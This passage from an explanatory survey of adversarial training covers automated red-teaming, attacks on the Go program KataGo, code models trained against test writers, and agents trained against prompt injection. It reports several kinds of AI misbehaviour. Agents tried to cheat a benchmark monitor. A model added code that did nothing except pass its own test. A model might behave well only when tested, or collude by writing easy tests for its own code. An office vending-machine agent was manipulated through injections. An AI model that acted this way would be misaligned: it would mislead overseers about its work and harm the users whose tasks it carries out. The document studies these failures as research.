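Christiano had a similar worry about looking inside a model for failures and then training on them. After many rounds, this could remove the failures that people understand and leave the ones they don't. He thought developers who found a potential catastrophe this way should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods.

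A model may also learn to recognise the adversary's tests and behave well only during them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that even a model very good at this would probably make an occasional mistake. Even if these mistakes were too rare for an adversary to find, they would make the model more likely to behave catastrophically than a harmless model. Estimating that small probability could therefore reveal a difference that adversarial training misses.

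### AI systems that find and repair failures

By 2026, AI systems could do much of the work that Redwood had needed contractors and researchers for. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of queries that tend to make a model break its rules of conduct, such as queries in a particular language about a particular subject. A category resembles a pseudo-input, but testing it still requires real queries, so the method wouldn't find a failure that only the factors of RSA-2048 trigger. It can find failures that ordinary users could run into. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists sexist course names and enthusiastic recommendations for contraband among the responses to innocent queries.

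In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) automated the repair as well. Their agent starts from one example of a failure and proposes categories of queries that might cause similar failures. For each category it generates 20 harmful queries and 20 harmless counterparts, which help prevent the kind of overcaution that made Redwood's filter reject so many harmless sentences. It then retrains the model on most of the categories and tests it on the rest.

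The method worked well on the agent's own tests. One target was sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user who is wrong. After the repair, a small Qwen model failed on 5.3% of the harmful queries from categories left out of training. But on an outside benchmark for sycophancy, its failure rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that unseen categories are a weak check when the same agent invented them.

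Some evidence suggests that the loop itself helped. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many queries as they needed in a single batch and trained on the tenth that produced the worst answers. This left a failure rate of 12.7% against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) on unseen categories, well above their target of 5%. They think their agent did better partly because it chose new categories based on earlier results.

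In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents devise the training methods too. They gave teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours on each of ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them.

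The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on just one benchmark. It measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the other would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1/3.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and helped with almost every failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, as one would expect from overfitting to that benchmark.

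Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, while the 28 researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

A monitor caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

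In a separate trial, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The early version's score in simulated conversations rose to 65%, close to the released version's 72%.

The agents can't repair a failure until they can measure it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have no benchmark for a failure that is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Rare failures, the ones that worried Christiano, are therefore still the hardest to repair. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect problems even if the agents never cheat. Much of alignment research involves questions without clear criteria for a right answer, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers might then be confident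 that their next model is safe when it isn't.

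## Go programs that kept losing to new opponents

Redwood's labellers disagreed about one in ten of the adversarial snippets they checked, but in Go the rules determine who has won. The best Go programs play far better than any person, and they learn by playing against themselves. An idealised form of this self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though the same opponent loses to human amateurs.

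Any Go program may lose to a stronger player, so a lost game counts as a counterexample here only if KataGo lost because of a blunder that an ordinary human player would have avoided.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead. The amount of search per move is counted in "visits", each roughly one position examined. KataGo's network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to play above the level of the best humans.

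Wang and colleagues froze one version of KataGo and trained a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves so that it wouldn't copy KataGo's play. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights. An untrained network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so training began against an early version that did no searching and moved on to stronger versions as the adversary improved.

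The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary induced KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can't change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

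### Capturing a ring of stones

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to it are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. If a group is surrounded and can't be saved, good players usually treat it as dead and play elsewhere instead of finishing the capture.

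In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. When KataGo does, its surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from the outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the few stones inside it, which have hardly any liberties left. Instead, it keeps playing elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

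More search helps KataGo but doesn't stop the attack. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

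### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. For each, they compared an adversary from before the defence with one trained afterwards against the defended program. Computing time is given in days on one V100 graphics chip. Each new adversary started from an older one, so the figure in brackets covers only the new training.

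| Defence | Older adversary's wins | New adversary's wins | Cost of new adversary | Cost of defended program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known losing positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 (1,098) | 33,482 |
| Known losing positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 (293) | 41,511 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 (1,005) | 28,296 |
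| A different network architecture | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 2,632 (409) | 563 |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he began starting a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings of stones.

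The first two rows of the table show the same thing happening twice more. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary in the first row to KataGo's training, and by May that adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 days of chip time to turn an older adversary into one that won 75% of its games. The new adversary's rings were larger and more elongated.

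They found another kind of attack by starting from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned to capture rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked much less well against deeper search. After Wu added examples of the attack, it won none of 200 games.

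The second defence was a full counterexample-guided loop. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. Researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained program. With at least 16 visits, each retrained KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth new adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits.

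That adversary was descended from all the earlier ones, which might have given it an advantage. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary from the early version that predated the ring strategy, with no access to the intermediate KataGos. It also learned to capture rings, of a new and more complicated shape, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took 1,401 days of chip time, about 5% as much as training the program it beat. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to attack.

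Retraining KataGo took 282 days of chip time over the nine rounds, while training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Repairing a known failure therefore takes much less compute than finding one, but the defender is still worse off because it has to do both. Up to the last repair, the loop had used 4,391 days of chip time on attacks and repairs, and one more attack, which took 1,005 days, was enough to beat the result. The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended version won 66% of its games against the defended one at 4,096 visits, although both are far stronger than any human.

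### Changing the network

The third defence tested whether convolutional networks were the cause of the vulnerability. KataGo and the other leading programs vulnerable to the attack probably all use these networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. With enough search, it played at about the level of the best professionals.

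The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program without having trained against it. After further training, it won 78%, even at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took nearly five times as much compute in total as training the program, but most of that went into the adversary's earlier training against KataGo. The further training took less compute than training the program.

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers may recognise rings better. Ju, Wu and colleagues tested this design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024, revised 2025). A purely convolutional network and a mixed one each played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and the mixed one lost 23.9%. The mixed network judged these positions better,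 but this is weak evidence of a defence, because Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it. The pure transformer had looked much safer than the mixed network until someone trained a new adversary against it.

Pelrine could also beat the defended programs. He won against the transformer, which he found the easiest to beat, with a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits. He defeated the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt by copying the large rings that had beaten the May 2024 network. An earlier variant took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit.

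### Why the weakness kept coming back

Nine rounds may have been too few. KataGo quickly learned to beat each fixed adversary, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover them all. KataGo also got poor practice in the later rounds, because Tseng and colleagues saved computing power by stopping the training of the fifth to eighth adversaries while KataGo was still limited to 64 visits or fewer. Several of those adversaries did badly when KataGo searched more. A longer loop with stronger adversaries might have done better, but the loop showed little sign of being close to finishing, since the ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

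The attacks may also have been too similar. All nine new adversaries captured rings, and each started from the one before. They varied the ring's size and position and the arrangement of stones inside it, but KataGo faced only this one family of attacks. Self-play has a similar limitation, because a program that always plays a copy of itself may never explore positions that both copies misjudge. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since the transformer and convolutional programs all trained that way and all had it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would be a good test of this explanation.

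But a lack of variety can't fully explain why KataGo learned so little from the rings it did see. The variants are nearly the same to a human player, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the rest. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general fact that a surrounded ring can be captured.

Two experiments support the idea that the networks represent rings badly. Tseng and colleagues gave the transformer an 11 by 11 position that contained a ring and that Black was winning. At 512 visits, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues made a similar one-stone change and compared the activity inside KataGo's network for the two positions. The activity was much alike up to layer 25 but differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Training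 KataGo on cyclic positions had changed those same parts, even though the repair didn't carry over to new variants.

A reader of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, proposed that the attacks exploit the limits of looking ahead by delaying the disaster for so many moves that the network doesn't detect it. This fits the transformer's behaviour on the small board, where raising the search to 2,048 visits cut its estimate for White to 6.5% with the ring intact. It explains full-sized games less well, because KataGo can lose them even with millions of visits. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that rates a ring as safe directs little of the search towards it.

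### Human players in 2026

Top players can now also beat KataGo by ordinary means, but only with a handicap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against it 2–1, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he chose an opening that left less of the board to fight over and then protected his lead.

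A month later, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Researchers had first found the method by setting very weak programs against strong ones. This sounds like the cyclic attack, although the program named in the report is AlphaGo, which beat Ke in 2017. He said he would certainly have won then if he had known the method. In April 2026, KataGo's training project began using a new, larger network for self-play, so the win rates measured in 2023 and 2024 may not apply to the new network.

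## Code models trained against test writers

For most software, the only check on correctness is a set of tests, and a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Researchers noticed this early in automated program repair, where a tool changes a faulty program until it passes the project's tests. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reviewed 84 such repairs by hand and judged 11 correct and 61 wrong, with 12 left undecided. Passing the tests used to build a program while failing others is called test-suite overfitting.

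Language models also overfit to tests. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair 449 reported problems in real Python projects and write one test for each. Of the 229 repairs that passed the model's own test, 50 (21.8%) failed the project's hidden tests, compared with 33.0% for GPT-4o. The model then had up to 15 attempts to revise each repair that had failed its test. With Claude, 22 more repairs passed, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall share to 25.5%. In one case, the model added three text replacements that did nothing except satisfy the test. Each revision stopped as soon as the repair passed its one test, so the process never searched for another failure.

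### Scoring a test

In these counterexample-guided loops, one language model, the coder, writes a program, and a test writer searches for an input that makes the program fail. The coder is the learner, and the test writer is a heuristic adversary. Unlike the solver in Sketch, the test writer can't prove that no failure remains. These loops also differ from Sketch in their aim, which is to train the coder to do better on problems it hasn't seen.

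The training method is reinforcement learning. A model answers the same question several times, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. GRPO, a common version, measures each reward r against the group it came from:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer with a positive A becomes more likely, and one with a negative A becomes less likely.

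A test consists of an input I and the output O that a correct program should give. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, give a test a reward of 1 if it meets three conditions, and 0 otherwise:

$$C^{*}(I)=O,\qquad C_{\text{wrong}}(I)\neq O,\qquad (I,O)\notin\text{examples in the problem}$$

Here C* is a reference program that solves the problem, and C_wrong is one of the coder's recent failed attempts.

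One of their problems lists some of the scores during a football match and asks how many times, at most, the score could have been level. If the known scores are 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3, the answer is 4 (0:0, 1:1, 2:2 and 3:3). A buggy program returns 5, because it counts 2:2 at the end of one interval and again at the start of the next. The test writer found this counterexample, which is the last of these three tests:

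| Known scores | Expected output in the test | Reference program | Buggy program | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0, 2:2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0:0, 2:2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0:0, 2:2, 3:3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If the reference program didn't have to pass, the test expecting 7 would also earn a reward. The buggy program fails it, but so does every correct program, and the test writer could collect rewards by making up wrong answers. If the buggy program didn't have to fail, the test expecting 3 would earn a reward, and the test writer could settle for easy tests that expose nothing. The ban on examples matters when the problem statement already includes a case that the buggy program gets wrong, because the test writer could simply copy it. (The ban covers only exact copies, so changing one number may be enough to get around it.)

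Requiring everything from the start doesn't work well either, because a weak model almost never succeeds. If one test in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets A = 3.87 and the others get −0.26, which is a clear signal. If none succeed, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Xu and colleagues therefore wait until about 75% of the model's tests have correct outputs before also requiring that a buggy program fail.

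In one system, a single model writes both programs and tests, but only the dataset's own tests determine the coder's reward, so the counterexamples never train the coder directly. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model solved 20.6% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 18.5% after training only as a coder. Using its tests to choose among 32 attempts at each problem produced a larger gain, raising the score to 27.5%. The model trained only as a coder reached 21.1% with the same method.

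### Keeping coder and tester apart

Using generated tests to determine the coder's reward creates a risk of collusion. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a model that writes both the code and the tests could write easy tests for its own programs, because the reward for passing them would make up for the penalty for weak testing.

The rewards in Code-A1 show how this could happen. At first, the coder's reward is p, the share of tests it passes. The test writer's reward is half the share of valid tests, v, plus half the share that the program fails. A single model that collected both would receive

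$$p+\tfrac12 v+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12 v+\tfrac12 p$$

The total is 1.5 for valid tests that its program always passes but only 1 for valid tests that it always fails, so making the tests easier raises the total.

Code-A1 avoids this by training two separate models, each with its own reward, so the test writer can safely read the program it is attacking. *RM -RF* (2026), a paper on predicting whether tests are useful without running them, describes UTRL, a system that predates Code-A1 and also trains two models against each other.

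Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often collusion occurs. In their single-model comparison, they tried to prevent it by hiding the program from the model when it wrote tests. Collusion may also be less of a danger under GRPO, which compares a set of tests only with other sets written for the same prompt. Easy sets score worse in that comparison, regardless of the coder's reward.

For each question, Code-A1's coder writes eight programs, and the test writer writes eight sets of five tests for each program. The reference program checks the tests. If a test has the wrong expected output, the system corrects it and keeps the test for the coder, but the test writer gets no credit for validity. The system discards tests that crash the reference program or repeat another test in the set.

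Tests that the coder fails go into a "Mistake Book", a separate list for each question. When the question comes up again, the coder has to face these old tests as well as new ones, and its reward is the average of the two pass rates. The part of the test writer's reward that depends on difficulty becomes

$$\tfrac12\left(\text{pass rate on old tests}-\text{pass rate on new tests}+1\right)$$

Suppose the coder passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones. Its reward is 0.6. The test writer gets 0.7 for difficulty and, if all its tests are valid, 0.85 overall. The requirement to pass stored tests is less strict than in CEGIS, because the coder doesn't have to pass all of them and a test is removed once the coder has passed it often enough.

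Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 9,688 difficult questions. They report the average share of programs that passed the tests in three benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench:

| Parameters | Before training | Fixed tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
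| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but it beat training on fixed tests by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

One example shows what the test writer learned. The task was to list every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without repeating a set. The coder's program passed all the fixed tests but sometimes returned the same set twice. The test writer missed this bug before training, but afterwards it proposed the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, for which the only right answer is [−2, 1, 1].

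In further experiments with the smallest model, the coder's average fell from 57.0% to 55.0% when the test writer couldn't see the program. That is below the 55.9% average when one model played both roles, so separating the models seems to help only because it lets the test writer read the code. Removing the Mistake Book lowered the average from 57.0% to 55.8%, with lower scores on HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench but a slightly higher score on MBPP+.

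The most informative comparison used the finished test writer to produce a fixed set of tests, then trained a new coder on them. This coder reached 56.8%, close to the full loop's 57.0%. Even fixed tests from the untrained test writer gave 55.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a reasonable set of tests, and very little from the test writer adapting to the coder during training.

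### Where the correct answer comes from

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles by training the test writer against an adversary that supplies programs with bugs the test writer's current tests miss. To find these programs, the system samples several GPT-4o-mini solutions to a problem and looks for one that passes the generated test but fails at least one human-written test. The test writer predicts the output for each input it chooses, and a reference program checks the prediction.

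*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) uses one model as both coder and adversary. The adversary writes only test inputs, without expected outputs. A program fails if it crashes or doesn't finish, so the method needs no reference program. An input counts as useful if some of the coder's 16 programs pass and others fail.

| System | Source of the expected output | What the coder's training depends on |
|---|---|---|
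| Xu and colleagues | Test writer, checked by a reference program | The dataset's tests |
| Code-A1 | Test writer, corrected by a reference program | New tests and the Mistake Book |
| ATGEN | Test writer, checked by a reference program in training | Generated tests, in a separate experiment |
| ACE | None for the adversary's inputs | The dataset's tests and surviving the adversary's inputs |

Predicting outputs is hard, especially for the unusual inputs that expose bugs. When Li and colleagues rewarded their test writer for finding such inputs even if it got the output wrong, 62.6% of its inputs exposed the bug, but only 44.7% of its predicted outputs were correct. When they rewarded only complete, correct counterexamples, 47.5% of its inputs exposed the bug and 67.7% of its predicted outputs were correct. With either reward, about 30% of the tests had a correct output and exposed the bug.

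Training against new bugs worked slightly better than training on a fixed set of buggy programs. A test writer with 7 billion parameters produced correct counterexamples 14.4% of the time before training, 34.0% after reinforcement learning on the fixed set, and 37.0% after training with the adversary. Training on natural mistakes also worked better than training on deliberate ones. When the system prompted GPT-4o-mini to plant a subtle bug instead of solving the problem, the test writer's success rate was 32.7%, compared with 36.2% for the corresponding run with natural mistakes.

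ACE avoids the prediction problem, but its adversary can only find failures that stop a program. It would miss the football program and the one that repeats sets of three numbers, because they finish normally but return a wrong answer. The training needs no "ground-truth code", as Huang and colleagues say, but it does need ground-truth tests. A program enters the coder's training data only if it passes at least 80% of the dataset's tests and survives at least 30% of the adversary's inputs.

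With this combination, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests, another set of contest problems, and from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench. In a separate comparison on CodeContests, the full system scored 34.8%, while a version with inputs from an untrained generator scored 30.7%, which suggests that training the adversary helps. The paper doesn't explain why the full system scored so much lower in this comparison than in the main results.

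### Hidden tests and human-written tests

All these systems improve on benchmark tests that their test writers didn't write, so the coders didn't just learn to pass one test writer's tests. It is less clear that generated tests can replace human-written ones. Wang and colleagues describe their fixed tests as human annotations, but the training questions come from KodCode, whose creators call it a synthetic dataset. Code-A1's narrow lead may therefore be over tests that another model wrote.

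Other comparisons still favour tests that people have written or selected. Li and colleagues used ATGEN to choose among several programs for each problem, and 35.0% of its choices were correct. Their upper limit, which represents a human expert's tests, was 38.3%. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model used by Xu and colleagues scored 43.0% on LiveCodeBench when they used its own tests to choose among 32 programs. Using the problems' public tests instead gave 46.0%, and using both sets gave 46.2%.

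This fits an older result from program repair. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) compared two sets of tests for small student programs. Repair tools produced better patches with the instructor's tests, which followed the written requirements, than with tests generated automatically from a reference solution. The generated tests covered every branch of that solution, but a student's program can go wrong in places where the solution has no branch.

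### When the tests are wrong

A test with the wrong expected output penalises correct programs, and it may favour a program with the same mistake. Xu and colleagues calculate how much this matters when a system chooses the program that passes the most tests. Let α be the chance that a test has the wrong output, and let δ be the chance that a test correctly exposes a wrong program, taking the program that is hardest to expose. With N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

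$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

The bound applies only if δ is greater than α. With 32 programs, α = 10% and δ = 30%, bringing the bound down to 1% takes 402 tests. If α rises to 20%, it takes 1,608. The bound is very conservative, and in practice one test per program was enough to raise the trained 7-billion-parameter model from 37.0% to 48.8% on LiveCodeBench. But the bound also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. A model that misreads a problem may make the same mistake in several tests, and more such tests wouldn't help.

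Even after training, Code-A1's largest test writer often gave wrong outputs, and only 36.8% of its tests were correct on a benchmark of functions from real software. These errors don't mislead the coder during training, because the reference program corrects them first. When Wang and colleagues had the smallest test writer supply only inputs and took every output from the reference program, the coder's average hardly changed, at 56.6%. But the test writer became much worse at writing complete tests, which would matter where there is no reference program.

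A reference program can be wrong too. Xu and colleagues took theirs from submitted solutions that had passed all of a problem's tests, and kept only problems with at least 50 tests. That makes serious errors unlikely, but an overfitted program can still pass all the tests. If a reference program has an undetected bug, a correct test that exposes it earns no reward.

### Training without a reference program

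Li and colleagues tried rewarding a coder with generated tests instead of human-written ones. A coder trained on ATGEN's tests did better on two benchmarks than coders trained on tests from two weaker test writers. This is encouraging given that about a quarter of ATGEN's outputs were wrong. Unlike a CEGIS learner, a coder rewarded for the share of tests it passes can tolerate some errors. But ATGEN had itself learned from reference programs, so the approach still needs them to train the test writer.

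CURE, a 2025 system, trains a coder and a test writer on each other's feedback without reference programs. Wang and colleagues report that Code-A1 with 3 billion parameters averaged 66.2% on their three coding benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for a CURE model with 7 billion. Code-A1 started from a different model, one already specialised for programming, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether reference programs help.

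In ACE, nothing confirms that a test input is valid. If an input makes all 16 programs fail, the system discards it because it may break the rules of the problem. This also discards valid inputs that none of the programs can handle, which would be the most useful counterexamples. An invalid input that crashes only some of the programs stays in, and it favours programs that happen to tolerate bad input. Huang and colleagues also warn that the coder could learn to write programs that catch their own errors and carry on. Such programs would survive the adversary's inputs without being more correct.

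## AI agents trained against injected instructions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system, and attackers can target it through anything it reads. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. The agent may then forward a private file or send money to a stranger. Developers now train agents against such attacks with counterexample-guided loops, in which the agent is the learner and the adversary is another language model that writes injections.

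During training, a program can usually check from the agent's actions whether the agent completed the user's task or the attacker's goal, because the developers choose both.

### Why refusing doesn't solve the problem

A model can refuse a user's harmful request without losing anything of value, but an agent that encounters an injected instruction still has a legitimate user request to complete. The injected instruction often sits in the same email or web page as information the agent needs. An agent that stops whenever text looks suspicious resists injections, but anyone who can show it suspicious text can stop it from working.

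*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this drawback using utility under attack, the share of users' tasks that an agent completes while under attack. One of the defences it tests is PromptGuard, a detector that discards any tool output it flags. Against one kind of injection, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 46.2% to 0.2%, but utility under attack also fell, from 31.9% to 16.2%.

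High utility under attack doesn't prove that an agent is safe, because it can complete the user's task and carry out the injected instruction as well. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, therefore count the runs in which an agent completes only the user's task. Before any defensive training, their model completed 61.1% of users' tasks under attack, but only 39.6% safely. They reward the agent during training as follows:

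| Carried out the injection | Completed the user's task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | −0.2 |
| Yes | Yes or no | −1 |

An agent that always refuses gets a reward of −0.2 every time. Suppose another agent completes the task unless an injection succeeds, and injections succeed with probability p. Its average reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Refusing is therefore better only if the attacker succeeds more than 60% of the time.

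### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*, published on 15 July 2026, describes what is probably the largest project of this kind that a developer has made public. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to attack other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

Each training scenario specifies which text GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an injection, observes the response and tries again. It earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defenders, which should discourage it from specialising in one model's quirks. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

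OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier, weaker attackers in the same way for every production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, to keep its attack capabilities out of publicly available models.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI recreated an earlier contest in which people had tried to inject instructions into AI agents. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The real agent then cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancelled another customer's order.

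Those results concern GPT-Red's ability to attack, and GPT-5.1 dates from before OpenAI used these attackers in training. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, show how well the training worked. They include direct injections, where the attack is part of the prompt itself, and indirect ones, where it is in outside material that the model reads while working:

| Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
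|---|---|
| GPT-Red, the adversary used in training (direct) | Failed on 0.05% of injections |
| A technique discovered by an early version of GPT-Red (direct) | Success rate below 10%, compared with over 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections | One-sixth as many failures as the best model from four months earlier |
| Several benchmarks of indirect injections through developer tools and browsing | Over 97% correct |

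(The Hacker News (2026) identifies the earlier model in the third row as GPT-5.5.)

The 0.05% figure is the most impressive but the weakest evidence of general robustness, because the attacks come from the same adversary that supplied the training examples. The defended Go programs also beat old adversaries almost every time, then lost to new ones. OpenAI's announcement includes no results for an attacker trained from the start to beat GPT-5.6. The benchmarks in the last two rows are better evidence, although OpenAI chose them.

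The 0.05% is also a rate per attempt, whereas the 84% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 250 attempts would succeed at least once about 12% of the time. The real figure could be lower if successful attacks are concentrated in a few scenarios, or higher if the attacker learns from each attempt.

OpenAI checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer just by refusing more or doing less. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, including on tests designed to catch unnecessary refusals.

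### More successful attacks, weaker defence

He et al. tested whether an attacker that finds more failures produces a better defence. They used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. PISmith's injections succeeded against the Qwen3-4B agent at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks, and RL-Hammer's on 33.39%. The researchers kept every successful injection, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer, and trained a separate copy of the agent on each collection.

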